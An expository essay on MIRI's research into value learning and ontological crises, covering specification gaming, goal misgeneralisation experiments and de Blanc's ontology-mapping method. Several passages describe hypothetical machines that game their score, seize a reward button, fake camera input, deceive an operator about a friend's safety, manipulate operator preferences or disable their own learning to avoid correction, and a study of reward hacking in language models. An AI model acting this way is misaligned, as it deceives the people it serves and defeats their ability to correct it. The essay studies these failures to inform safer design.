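# MIRI's work on value learning and ontological crises

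## The two papers, and why goals could not be written by hand

Value learning means trying to have a machine work out what to pursue from data about people, instead of from a goal its programmers wrote. An ontological crisis occurs when a machine with a goal framed in one description of the world adopts a better description and then has no clear way to apply the goal. Two short papers from MIRI, a Californian nonprofit, set out these problems four years apart.

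In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, Peter de Blanc examined what happens to an agent's goals when its description of the world changes. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published the paper in May 2011. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Nate Soares asked how a machine could acquire a good goal in the first place. MIRI released his report in January 2015 as the last of six on its research agenda, according to its announcement, *New report*.

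Soares later revised the paper. An AAAI symposium had accepted it, but MIRI announced in its *May 2016 Newsletter* that he would present it instead at an ethics workshop of IJCAI-16, a large AI conference in New York that July. A 2018 book reprinted it. Even the abstracts differ. The 2015 one opens with "a superintelligent machine", while the later one opens with "autonomous AI systems" and describes the proposals as "early ideas". The 2015 version argues at length against writing goals by hand.

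MIRI has since moved away from this kind of work. In a strategy update, MIRI (2024) said that it had begun focusing on "Agent Foundations", the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems, in 2013, and that policy and communication now came first. In an end-of-year post, MIRI (2024) added that alignment research had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". In August 2024, MIRI researcher Abram Demski reported in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that the institute had eliminated its Agent Foundations team and that he had been out of a job for a little over a month.

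### A machine, its map and its score

For de Blanc, an agent is any person or thing that acts to achieve a goal. A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, keeps a map of the flat, divided into squares marked clean or dirty, and uses it to predict what will happen if it turns left or goes back to its charger. The map and the rules for predicting are the cleaner's world-model. The squares and their marks are its ontology, the things that make up the model. (De Blanc uses "model" and "ontology" almost interchangeably, but separating them makes the problem he raised easier to see.) A utility function gives every possible outcome a number, and the agent acts to make that number as high as it can. For the cleaner, the number might be the count of clean squares.

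The count of clean squares is the same whether a vase on the floor is whole or broken, even if the map marks the vase as an obstacle.

De Blanc assumed that a programmer who understands a map like this can assign the numbers by hand. For him, the problem begins when the machine replaces the map with one that has no squares. Soares doubted this assumption. He thought the hand-written numbers would be wrong from the start for any goal worth giving to a very capable machine.

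### The smile recogniser

Soares was arguing against a common hope that a superintelligent machine, one far more capable than any person, would do well with a simple goal. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, had suggested in 2007 that a machine would be curious and creative if its goal were to find observations that look unpredictable at first but that it can quickly learn to compress. Soares pointed out that the machine could score more easily by building devices that encrypt very regular data, watching the random-looking output for a long time, and then having the devices reveal the key. The key would make a vast stretch of apparent noise compressible, so the machine would meet its goal without discovering anything.

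His main example came from Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), Hibbard also rejected hand-written rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, because he worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He wanted machines to have emotions instead of laws. Relatively simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire the finished recogniser into a much more intelligent machine, so that signs of human happiness acted as its reward.

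Soares groups this with goals that people specify directly, which is a little odd, since the recogniser learns from examples. But the instruction to bring about as much as possible of whatever the recogniser detects is hand-written, and the recogniser stops learning once the engineers hard-wire it.

The machine scores for a smiling person and for anything else that sets off the recogniser. If it can rearrange matter on a large scale, making people is an inefficient way to score, because they are large and slow to produce. A doll two centimetres tall with a person's proportions has about a millionth of a person's volume, so the material of one body would make a million smiling dolls. Soares pictured the possible outcomes as a space with three axes: how many human-shaped objects show what looks like positive emotion, how big they are on average, and how much they matter morally. Nearly all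 of human history sits in one small region of that space, where the smiling objects are about two metres tall and matter a great deal, so a count of smiles is a fair measure of something good. The highest counts are far outside that region, where the objects are tiny and have no minds.

Hibbard himself had warned against reducing a machine's values to a single number such as average human happiness, since the deaths of unhappy people would raise it. He preferred a machine that valued people as a mother values each of her children. But his column gives no rule for weighing one person's happiness against another's, and any rule the engineers chose would still take its inputs from the recogniser.

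The dolls are one case of a general pattern. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, described it in a 2014 comment that Soares quotes. Russell wrote that when a system optimises a function of *n* variables but the objective depends on only *k* of them, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and the result may be very bad if people care about one of those variables. The objective of Hibbard's machine leaves out size and moral worth. Soares compared the pattern to linear programming, where a best solution can always be found at a corner of the permitted region.

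Russell's "often" does not specify when this happens. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) contains a theorem for one class of cases. Suppose an outcome has *L* attributes that compete for limited resources, and the machine's score rises with *J* of them, where *J* is smaller than *L*, and ignores the rest. If the optimisation settles on a final outcome, every ignored attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If an ignored attribute were above that value, the machine could lower it slightly, spend the freed resources on an attribute that counts, and score higher, so the optimisation would not yet have settled. How much people lose depends on how low these lowest values are. Under a further condition on what is feasible and what people value, the true value of the outcome falls below any given level if they are low enough.

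This covers machines that push a score as high as it will go. In a footnote Soares mentions the alternative of a "limited optimization" system that does not push so hard, calls it promising, and leaves it aside. A forum post, *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, works through a version of the idea. A machine must keep the output of a widget factory at some ordinary level, and it loses points by the square of any deviation. Its expected loss is then

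(average output − target)² + variance of output.

Running the factory normally takes care of the first term. The second, the variance, remains because accidents happen, and the machine can keep shrinking it by building spare capacity, taking control of its suppliers and removing people who might interfere. A modest target is therefore not safe merely because it is modest, though this argument establishes little more than an incentive. How far a machine would go depends on what it can do and on what else its score includes.

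People who hear about the dolls tend to suggest banning them, but the score would still reward the number of smiles, so the machine's search would move to the nearest route still open. If the smiles must come from real humans, a good plan is to drug them. If drugs are also banned, the machine can stimulate the pleasure centres of their brains directly. Soares did not think that a long enough list of bans would fix this. Even if the machine found no bad route, it would still be searching for one, and he considered it imprudent to build such a machine.

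Hibbard had met the objection years earlier. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, had asked in a draft chapter whether the machine would tile the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces, and he raised the objection again in the blog post *Magical Categories*. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) answered that this scenario contradicts itself, because it needs a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human one. This answer seems wrong, because the part of the machine that makes plans may be able to tell a doll from a person, but the score comes from the recogniser, which Hibbard had described as relatively simple. (Language models have since made it a practical question whether the part that understands people could supply the score instead.) Hibbard also replied that engineers can train even a basic network to tell tiny smiley faces from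 human faces. But they can do this only for fakes they think of, so this reply has the same weakness as the patches.

Hibbard (2012), in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, later conceded that the machine would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. This is not quite the flaw that Soares's footnote says he acknowledged. He still held that the smiley-face argument was an error, and now a moot one. If anything, the flaw he admitted is worse than the dolls, because a perfect recogniser would not fix it. By 2008 he had made the target "long-term life satisfaction", and people whom a machine had altered to be content with very little would really have that.

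### A circuit that became a radio

Nobody had built the kind of machine Soares was worried about, but he could point to an experiment that used a much weaker search. *The Evolved Radio*, a 2002 paper by Bird and Layzell, describes attempts to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that puts out a steady repeating signal, from ten transistors and a board of programmable switches. A genetic algorithm tried out candidate circuits on the physical board, scored them, and combined the better ones into the next generation. The target frequency was 25 kHz. Randomly connected transistors rarely oscillate, so to get the process started Layzell had to give points for a strong output even when it was only noise.

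Ten of the twenty runs produced true oscillators, within 1 per cent of the target frequency. Some other circuits also scored well, but an oscilloscope showed that they were not oscillating stably. They seemed to be amplifying radio signals from PCs elsewhere in the laboratory, which stayed steady enough over the two-millisecond sampling period for the circuits to score well. The tracks of the printed circuit board served as the aerial.

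Soares slightly oversimplifies the story. Half of the hardware runs worked, and the evolved circuits failed to oscillate when Bird and Layzell simulated them, whereas in his version the algorithm would have produced an ordinary oscillator in simulation and went wrong only on real hardware. Part of the trouble was also visible in advance, since Layzell had knowingly rewarded noise. The radio is still a good example of what Soares calls an unforeseen maximum, a high-scoring solution that nobody had pictured when they chose the score. Some of the working oscillators also stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench, which a designer would probably not have thought to rule out.

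### The premise about human values

Soares relied on a thesis of Yudkowsky's to get from the claim that a goal with something important missing goes wrong to the claim that nobody can write an adequate goal by hand. He was open about not arguing for the thesis, which is that human values are complex and fragile. They are complex in that no short formula such as Schmidhuber's generates all of them, and fragile in that failure along a single dimension ("too little respect for freedom" is his example) could destroy nearly all the value of an outcome.

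Fragility matters more to the argument than it may seem, because the harm done by omitting a value depends on how values combine. Suppose ten things matter about an outcome, each scored from 0 to 1, and the machine's goal omits one, which optimisation then drives to 0. If the outcome's value is the average of the ten scores, the omission lowers it by at most 0.1, but if it is their product, the value falls to 0.

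One has to look elsewhere for evidence. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) drew on the psychology of motivation, moral psychology and neuroeconomics. Such research can show that people's motives are many and untidy, but it bears much less on fragility, or how bad a world would be with one good thing missing. Someone could accept the story of the dolls and still think that a careful list of twenty goods would turn out tolerably well.

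The dolls are some evidence against that person's view. They lack only an inner life, yet a galaxy full of them would be worth nothing, so at least one dimension of value acts like a factor in a product, where a single zero makes the total zero. It is less clear how many other dimensions work this way, and whether a patient author would overlook them.

Assuming the thesis, Soares concluded that specifying value by hand is "difficult if not impossible". He used the same words to describe writing a rule for recognising a cat in a video. Programs can recognise cats because engineers gave up on writing the rule and trained them on examples instead.

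## A data set of happy people: what examples leave undecided

Soares wanted to give a machine its goal roughly the way engineers teach a program to recognise cats. In his sketch, the machine builds a causal model of the world from a lot of data and has some way of rating outcomes. People supply examples of outcomes labelled good or bad, and each label changes the ratings of various possible outcomes. The machine then takes the action whose predicted outcome has the best rating.

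Soares rejected the simpler option of giving the operator a reward button, because a clever enough machine would behave well only until it could take control of the button. The labels therefore have to describe the state of the world, and the machine has to extend them to states nobody has labelled.

### Two rules that fit the same labels

In Soares's example, the data set contains real happy people, labelled good, and real people suffering pointlessly, labelled bad. One rule that fits the data is that anything human-shaped that looks happy is good. Another rule also requires a brain. Everyone in the data has a brain, so both rules get every label right, and a million more examples of the same kind would not separate them. A smiling doll labelled worthless would separate them, but Soares thought people could easily leave it out because the point seems too obvious to make.

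Suppose the machine has 1,000 units of resources, and that keeping one person happy takes 100 units and building a smiling doll takes 1. If it uses them all on people, it gets 10 happy faces, which score 10 points under either rule. If it uses them all on dolls, it gets 1,000 happy faces, which score 1,000 points under the looks-happy rule and nothing under the brain rule.

A machine builds dolls even if it strongly doubts the looks-happy rule. If it gives that rule a probability of only 2 per cent and chooses by the probability-weighted average score, dolls get 20 points and people get 10. It would choose people only if it were more than 99 per cent sure that brains matter. The data included no dolls, so the two rules gave the same scores for every example, but the machine's search for a high score leads it to the one kind of outcome where the rules give different scores.

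Soares compared this to an old story about a program trained to spot tanks hidden among trees. Somebody had photographed the tanks on a cloudy day and the empty woods on a sunny one, so the program learned to tell dark pictures from bright ones. It did very well on held-back photographs from the same two days but badly on new ones. The story is a parable whose details vary with the teller, but something similar did happen in the laboratory of Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher. His program sorted bugs on microscope slides with remarkable accuracy by using the size of the bubbles, which varied with the day the slides were prepared.

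### Wind, hills and brains

Soares's remedy was ambiguity identification, in which the machine should identify the features of an outcome that its examples leave undecided and ask its operators about the ones that matter. He was not confident that this would go well. He imagined a machine that spends its first week asking about wind patterns and its second about differences in elevation, and asks about brains only long after the programmers have lost interest. If the data leave 2,000 features undecided and the operators answer 20 questions a day (invented figures again), a machine that asks in random order will take 50 days on average to reach the question about brains.

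A machine could do better by asking first about whatever would change its plans most. It can easily shelter people from the wind, so the answer about wind hardly matters, whereas the answer about brains determines whether it chooses 10 people or 1,000 dolls. With the 2 per cent probability above, asking about brains before acting raises the expected score from 20 to 29.8, since there is a 2 per cent chance of 1,000 points and a 98 per cent chance of 10. This seems to deal with wind and hills, but it doesn't help a machine that has never considered that having a brain could matter.

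When Soares announced the paper on a forum, one commenter told him that ambiguity identification was a classic question in research on how people learn concepts, and he added references. Asked whether the paper covered the existing literature on preference learning, he answered "Not really". Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues discussed the technical options in more detail in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2016 MIRI research agenda. They noted that ordinary neural networks tend to be overconfident and so do not flag ambiguous cases by default. Bayesian classifiers, which keep probabilities over their own parameters, can be uncertain about the right cases, but only if they already have the right variables, such as one for how much brightness matters.

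The most promising option they described was "Knows What It Knows" (KWIK) learning, which dates from 2008. A KWIK learner keeps every hypothesis that is still plausible and gives an answer only when all of them agree. Otherwise it outputs "don't know", and a person supplies the label. A learner that held both the looks-happy rule and the brain rule would output "don't know" when shown a plan to build dolls, and one answer from the person would eliminate the looks-happy rule.

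Under the right conditions, such a learner makes no critical errors and asks only a limited number of questions, but the limit may be large. If each question is only guaranteed to eliminate one rule, the learner may need one question fewer than the number of rules, and 20 features that may or may not matter give more than a million combinations. Taylor and colleagues knew of efficient methods only for simple families of hypotheses. The guarantees also require one of the hypotheses to be correct, which is a lot to assume about human values. A variant that relaxes this requirement can need a number of labels that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

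Asking also helps only if the machine has an incentive to learn the answer. The machine in Soares's sketch acts on its current ratings. If it rates dolls highly and predicts that further labels will lower that rating, it has a reason to remove its own learning mechanism, because more dolls will result. Armstrong (2015), at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, studied this incentive in *Motivated Value Selection*. He found a full solution for agents that hold probabilities over several utility functions, but he warned that this requirement might be too restrictive, since nobody yet knew how to build general agents of that kind.

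### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) later gave a simple demonstration of two goals fitting the same training data in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents to play CoinRun, a platform game in which the player starts on the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and tries to reach a coin. They used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. Reaching the coin earned 10 points, and nothing else earned any. In all 100,000 training levels the coin was at the far right, next to a wall, so agents earned the same reward whether their goal was to get the coin or to go right.

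Researchers trained the agent for 200 million time steps, then moved the coin to random places. The agent still dodged obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, even though the reward had been correct throughout. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them for the wrong goal.

An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it quite often. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment with 50,000 test levels and found that the trained agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of them, compared with 55.50 per cent for a player that moved and jumped rightwards at random.

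Even "go right" was a guess about what the agent had learned, since "go to the wall" would have produced the same behaviour. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went straight through every time. But the critic, the part of the agent that estimates how much reward is coming, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. So two parts of the agent had learned different wrong goals from the same data.

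The problem seemed easy to fix. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent did much better when just 2 per cent of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough. If the same held for values, adding a few dolls to the data set might be enough too.

Later results suggest that a few examples separating the right goal from the wrong one may not be enough. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues trained agents in three maze games. In one, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the corner. In two of the three games, ordinary training went wrong until about 10 per cent of the levels separated the two goals. They also proved that a small share can be too few. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and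 a fraction α of the levels separates the goals, an agent with the wrong goal scores, on average, at most α below the best possible score. Training that stops within α of the best possible score can therefore stop at that agent.

They also tested a remedy in which an adversary chooses the training levels, favouring those where the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable score, so that the rare, informative levels become common in training. In the cheese-in-the-corner maze, every version of the method worked when 1 per cent of the levels were informative. In a game with keys and chests, one version did worse than ordinary training because its estimate of the best achievable score was wrong. An adversary that could edit levels sometimes succeeded even when the original set had no informative levels. This is encouraging for Soares's problem, because nobody would need to think of dolls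 in advance. But somebody would still have to score the dolls correctly once the adversary had produced them, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues assumed a reliable reward in such cases.

When several goals fit an agent's training, it is hard to predict which one the agent will learn. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, favouring colour over shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes and found that they tended to favour shape over colour. They tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, and the choices were fairly consistent. A single score for each object correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73 per cent of held-out pairs. Goals learned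 in an early stage of training also persisted after training on a later one.

The effect also appears in language models. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes models trained on questions whose right answer was always option A. The models learned to choose answers by position, although every training example was correct. Further training without the bias reversed the shift only unevenly. A lemma in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states more generally that training in an environment that does not distinguish between goals may produce an agent with the wrong one.

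Two groups let a CoinRun agent ask for help, which makes the game a small test of ambiguity identification. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) found that help from a supervisor consistently improved results, but the methods that relied on the agent's internal state asked for help only after the agent had made mistakes. The internal state did not seem to represent the coin at all. This is worse than the case of the machine that asks about wind and hills, because that machine eventually asks the relevant question, which is about brains.

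Armstrong and colleagues, at the company Aligned AI, had more success with a proprietary algorithm. It compared the training levels with 50 new ones, without reward information from the new levels, and formed two candidate goals. A person then looked at one picture for each goal and chose between them. After further training on the chosen goal, the agent got the coin in 71.70 per cent of levels, compared with 65.42 per cent for an agent that pursued the average of both goals without asking. The question helped, but the agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels, and a game with two obvious candidate goals is an easy test for this method.

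### Learning from what people do

A machine that models people well may not need to ask many questions, because it might already be able to infer that people care more about brains than about breezes. Soares therefore considered another design, which he called "do what I mean". Engineers would label part of the world-model as the model of the operator and write rules for extracting the operator's preferences from it. Those preferences would then determine the ratings.

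Inverse reinforcement learning, one approach of this kind, looks for a reward that would explain observed behaviour. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which finds behaviour that earns a given reward. Taylor and colleagues noted that by 2016 engineers had used the inverse method to fly autonomous helicopters as well as human pilots do.

Soares thought that the existing versions missed part of the problem, and he gave the example of an operator whose friend has to go into hiding. The machine can take the friend to safety, or it can abandon the friend somewhere dangerous and use the resources it saves to improve the operator's life. Either way, it tells the operator that the friend is safe, and the operator believes it. The betrayal looks better to the operator, although most people would reject it if they knew the facts. The machine would have to judge each outcome by what the operator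 would think if they knew what had really happened.

Soares also worried that the machine might change the operator's preferences. If it rates outcomes by how well they satisfy those preferences, it can score well by making the preferences easier to satisfy. He pointed out that engineers cannot simply forbid it to influence the operator, because every question it asks has some influence.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) modelled a version of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, with arithmetic similar to that of the dolls. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the machine can achieve 10 points by serving the operator as she is. It could instead alter her to want something trivial, which would be worth 1,000 points by her new wishes and 5 by her old ones. If it thinks there is even a 1 per cent chance that the new wishes are the ones that count,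 altering her is worth almost 15 points. The model also shows that a machine that knows an irrational person's preferences exactly can gain by overriding her choices, since it can make her pursue her own goals better than she does. Armstrong and Mindermann conceded that the model did not yet capture notions such as self-determination.

### One choice, three explanations

Their main result concerns whether behaviour reveals preferences in the first place. To explain what someone does, a machine needs a reward, meaning what the person wants, and a planner, meaning the way the person gets from wants to actions, mistakes included. It observes neither. Take a woman in a café who chooses cake over salad:

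| What she wants | How she chooses | What she takes |
|---|---|---|
| Cake | Takes the option she values more | Cake |
| Salad | Takes the option she values less | Cake |
| Neither | Takes cake whatever she wants | Cake |

All three explanations fit, and watching her for a year would not show which is right. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that even if a machine knows what a person would do in every situation, any reward can be paired with some planner that yields exactly that behaviour. So whatever the machine does based on a guess about the reward, some reward that fits the behaviour would make its loss at least half as large as the worst loss possible.

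The paper's surprising result is that the usual solution, preferring the simplest explanation, fails. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the reward and the planner together. Turning "wants cake, chooses well" into "wants salad, chooses badly" takes only a couple of minus signs, so the two are about equally simple. An explanation in which she wants nothing and just behaves as she does is close to the shortest possible, because any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce her behaviour.

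The true explanation is probably longer. She may want to eat healthily but give in when she is tired, in which case the program has to record when she gives in and how badly. Real biases involve many such details. In one experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the true explanation is longer, using qualitative arguments, but the problem of the reversed reward does not depend on this conjecture.

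Nobody who knew the woman would take the reversed explanation seriously. People constantly judge one another's wishes and lapses, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that people must share assumptions that do not come from observation alone, and they hoped that a machine with a few such assumptions could infer the rest from enough data.

Even a modest assumption rules out both the reversed explanation and the one in which she wants nothing. Suppose she usually takes what she values more, and the odds of her choosing cake rise exponentially with the difference in value, which is a standard model of a person who makes random slips. If she takes cake seven times in ten, the difference is the natural logarithm of 7/3, or about 0.85 in favour of cake.

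The answer is still wrong if those seven cakes were lapses, because this model treats repeated weakness as desire. A better model would allow for temptation, and might take into account that she never keeps cake at home. Researchers have built models that infer particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, together with preferences. The theorem shows that someone has to supply assumptions of this sort, but not that they must be many or hard to write. The theorem therefore seems less damaging to value learning than it first appears, though a short list of human failings could leave out something important, just as a short list of human goods could.

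More evidence might come from how a person reaches a decision. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which only one unlikely hand can beat. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, which favour her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he will. The two rewards are exact opposites, but calling fits both. Her reasoning would show which reward she has, since she would be calculating from the cards in the first case and from Bob's manner in the second. But to read her reasoning, the machine would have to know which part of her brain represents the cards and which represents Bob.

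## A corridor and a diamond: keeping a goal when the world-model changes

A machine's goal also has to refer to something, in this case part of its world-model. De Blanc gave the example of an agent that must keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its programmers taught it classical physics and defined temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, its new ontology may contain no atoms, in which case the agent can no longer calculate how well it is meeting its goal.

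Before anyone switched the agent on, De Blanc wanted to have an automatic procedure for translating its hand-written utility function into any other model it might adopt.

### Four squares become five

De Blanc's method applies to finite-state models whose states the agent does not observe directly. At each step the agent acts, the model moves to a new state that depends on the action and the current state, and the new state produces a sensor reading. For each action *x*, a transition matrix Tˣ lists the probability of each next state given each current state. A sensor matrix A lists the probability of each reading in each state.

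In his example, a robot believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and it stays put if it tries to go past an end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its utility function U is 1 at the right end and 0 elsewhere. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares.

De Blanc translates the goal with a map φ from new states to old ones. The map gives probabilities, so one new square can count partly as one old square and partly as another. The new utility function, written U∘φ, gives each new square the average of the old scores, weighted by those probabilities. If a new square counts 0.3 as an old square worth 10 points and 0.7 as one worth nothing, it is worth 3 points.

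The hard part is choosing φ. If the two models had the same structure under different names, φ could pair each state with its twin. Otherwise de Blanc looks for the nearest thing to a perfect pairing. He adds a reverse map from old states to new ones, which he writes φ⁻¹ although it need not be a true inverse, and he chooses both maps so that each model simulates the other as well as possible. To predict a move in the new corridor using the old model, one translates the robot's position with φ, makes the move in the old model, and translates the result back with φ⁻¹. With 0 marking the old model and 1 the new one, the aim is for

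φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ to be close to T₁ˣ, and A₀φ to be close to A₁,

and for the same to hold in the other direction. Readings need no translating back, because the sensors stay the same. (The paper's printed formula has an extra map in the sensor terms, which does not fit the sizes of the matrices. The version here follows its prose.)

De Blanc measures closeness by Kullback-Leibler divergence, which shows how far predicted probabilities *q* fall short of true probabilities *p*:

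D(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q).

In the corridor every move and every reading is certain, so the sum reduces to −log *q*, where *q* is the probability that the translated model assigns to the right answer. With logarithms to base 2, this is zero if *q* is 1, one bit if *q* is a half, two bits if it is a quarter, and infinite if it is 0. The best pair of maps has the lowest total over all states, actions and readings in both directions.

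De Blanc searched for it with a hill-climbing program, which starts from random maps and keeps making small improvements. The program got stuck at several different solutions, and the best of ten runs gave the map below. The last three columns show what the map does to his goal, what it would do to a different goal, and how often a square translated into the old model and back returns as the same square.

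| New square | Counts as | Score if the goal was the old right end | Score if the goal was the old second square | Chance of returning to itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | Old 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.715 |
| 3 (middle) | Old 2 (0.503) or old 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.503 | 0.276 |
| 4 | Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.715 |
| 5 (right end) | Old 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

φ matches the ends of the new corridor with the ends of the old one. If it paired the new right end only with an old middle square, the old model would assign zero probability to the reading the robot gets there, and the divergence between the two models would be infinite. So the robot walks to the new right end, as most people would expect.

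But the right end is an easy case, because both corridors have one and the robot can see it. If the goal had been the old second square, the robot would now go to the new second square, and the middle square would have about half as much utility. The old second square was one step from the left end and two steps from the right end. No square in the new corridor meets both conditions. If the programmer chose the square because it is next to a socket on the left wall, the new second square is correct, but if she wanted the robot two steps from a door on the right, the robot should stand in the middle. The method can't take her reason into account, because it chooses φ without using the utility function.

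The same gap matters when the new model is much finer than the old one. Suppose a corridor of 10 squares turns out to have 100, and the goal gives an extra point for each old square further right. If each block of ten new squares counts as one old square, the robot gets the maximum score as soon as it enters the last block and has no reason to continue to the end. A map that blended neighbouring squares would smooth out these steps, but the criterion does not require a smooth goal.

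De Blanc's remark that after a round trip "we can nearly recover our initial information" is true of the end squares, but the middle square is more likely to come back as either of its neighbours (about 0.36 each) than as itself. The translated old model also predicts badly from the middle. If the robot moves right from there, it arrives at square 4, but the model gives that result a probability of only 0.36 and gives 0.496 to the right end, two squares from the middle. Some loss is unavoidable, because four states cannot represent five squares separately. But the method returns a translated goal even when the best match is poor.

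De Blanc called the method ad hoc and too slow for large models, and he left open what to do when an agent's sensors change or when its models are continuous. He hoped to start a discussion, and a thread on the forum LessWrong, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, began within days. One commenter thought the philosophical problems were so hard that looking for specific algorithms was "doomed or at least highly premature". Another asked why he had chosen Kullback-Leibler divergence, whose value can change when *p* and *q* are swapped. De Blanc did not justify the choice, and another measure might produce a different map. The asymmetry seems less worrying, since he tests each model against the other and always treats the untranslated model as the truth.

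A more serious problem is that φ depends only on how states respond to actions and what readings they produce. I think the corridor example hides this.

If a real person and a lifelike doll looked and behaved the same in the old model, φ could swap them and fit equally well, even if the programmer had given one a high score and the other nothing. The map must also match every new state to something old, so a goal always carries over, even if its object never existed. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (Pärnpuu, 2016) gives the example of a machine told to find somebody's sister when there is no sister. On discovering this, the machine should drop the goal.

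### The diamond machine

Human goals are hard to define for reasons unrelated to world-models. To set those reasons aside, *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) considers a machine that only has to make diamond. Its score is the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, added up over time.

Even this goal is hard to attach to AIXI, an ideal agent with unlimited computing power that Marcus Hutter described in 2000. AIXI considers every computer program that could be generating its observations and rewards. A program of *n* bits starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so simpler explanations count for more, and AIXI discards programs that predict wrongly. It then takes the action with the highest expected reward. A program that predicts a camera's images well probably contains something that corresponds to atoms, but it could represent them in any format,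 and the programmers would not know where to look. Soares called the task of finding these representations ontology identification. A machine could run into this problem long before it discovered new physics, because reorganising its memory to save space could break a goal that depends on the old format.

Yudkowsky considered what happens if programmers get round this by fixing the format of the world-model. Suppose they know about atoms but not about nuclei. They build a machine whose models contain indivisible atoms, labelled by type, and whose utility function counts atoms labelled carbon that have four carbon neighbours. Later, the machine's experiments show that atoms have parts.

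Suppose the machine now assigns a probability of 0.999999 to worlds where atoms have parts. Those worlds contain no indivisible carbon atoms, so its utility function scores them 0 whatever the machine does. Its choices therefore depend only on the remaining one-in-a-million chance that atoms are indivisible. If they are, something else must explain the experimental results. For example, an enormous computer built of indivisible atoms might be simulating nuclear physics and feeding the results to the machine's sensors.

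The machine could turn a mountain of graphite into what people call diamond. This scores 0 if atoms have parts, and 0 if they do not, because the diamonds are then only simulated. It could instead try to influence whoever runs the computer. If that would produce 1,000 points' worth of diamond in the outside world, and the probability that the computer exists is 0.000001, the expected score is 0.000001 × 1,000, or 0.001. So the machine leaves the graphite alone and tries to influence the simulators. Stronger evidence for nuclei would not change this choice, since any chance above zero beats a certain 0. Allowing only models with indivisible atoms would not help either, because the giant computer would then be the simplest explanation left.

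De Blanc's map φ could in principle repair the goal, because it would pair the old model's carbon atom with a carbon nucleus and its electrons, which behave much the same way in most experiments. But nobody could compute such a map for a model of the universe. Soares cited the paper as a preliminary examination and considered the problem open.

One way to avoid an ontological crisis is to define the goal by what the machine observes, as AIXI does with its rewards, because the set of possible observations stays the same however the machine explains them. De Blanc and Soares both rejected this option because the machine could tamper with its observations, as with the reward button. Soares's example is a machine that earns reward when its video feed contains smiling faces, so it puts a photograph of them in front of the camera. Better cameras would only make a convincing fake harder to produce.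 The machine will make real diamonds only if that is the easiest way to get the right images, and using a photograph of a diamond is easier.

### Is carbon-14 carbon?

The obvious repair is to redefine a carbon atom as one with six protons in its nucleus. Most carbon nuclei have six neutrons, but those of carbon-14 have eight. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds but is radioactive, and half of it decays in about 5,700 years. Whether it should count depends on what the diamonds are for. It would be acceptable in a cutting tool, but might not be in an heirloom meant for the very distant future. The old goal doesn't settle this, because whoever wrote it did not know that carbon atoms could differ in this way.

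The same question arises for a more important value, concern for people. Someone who has only met humans and rocks can value "people" without defining what makes something a person. Once she learns that minds depend on brains, and that chimpanzees have many of the same brain parts as humans but no human language, she has to decide which parts matter. Any rule for translating her concern for people into a concern for brains determines how much chimpanzees count, whether or not the person who wrote the rule considered them.

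The machine could ask its programmers about such cases. But it may also define a programmer in terms of indivisible atoms, and then it could not identify anyone to ask.

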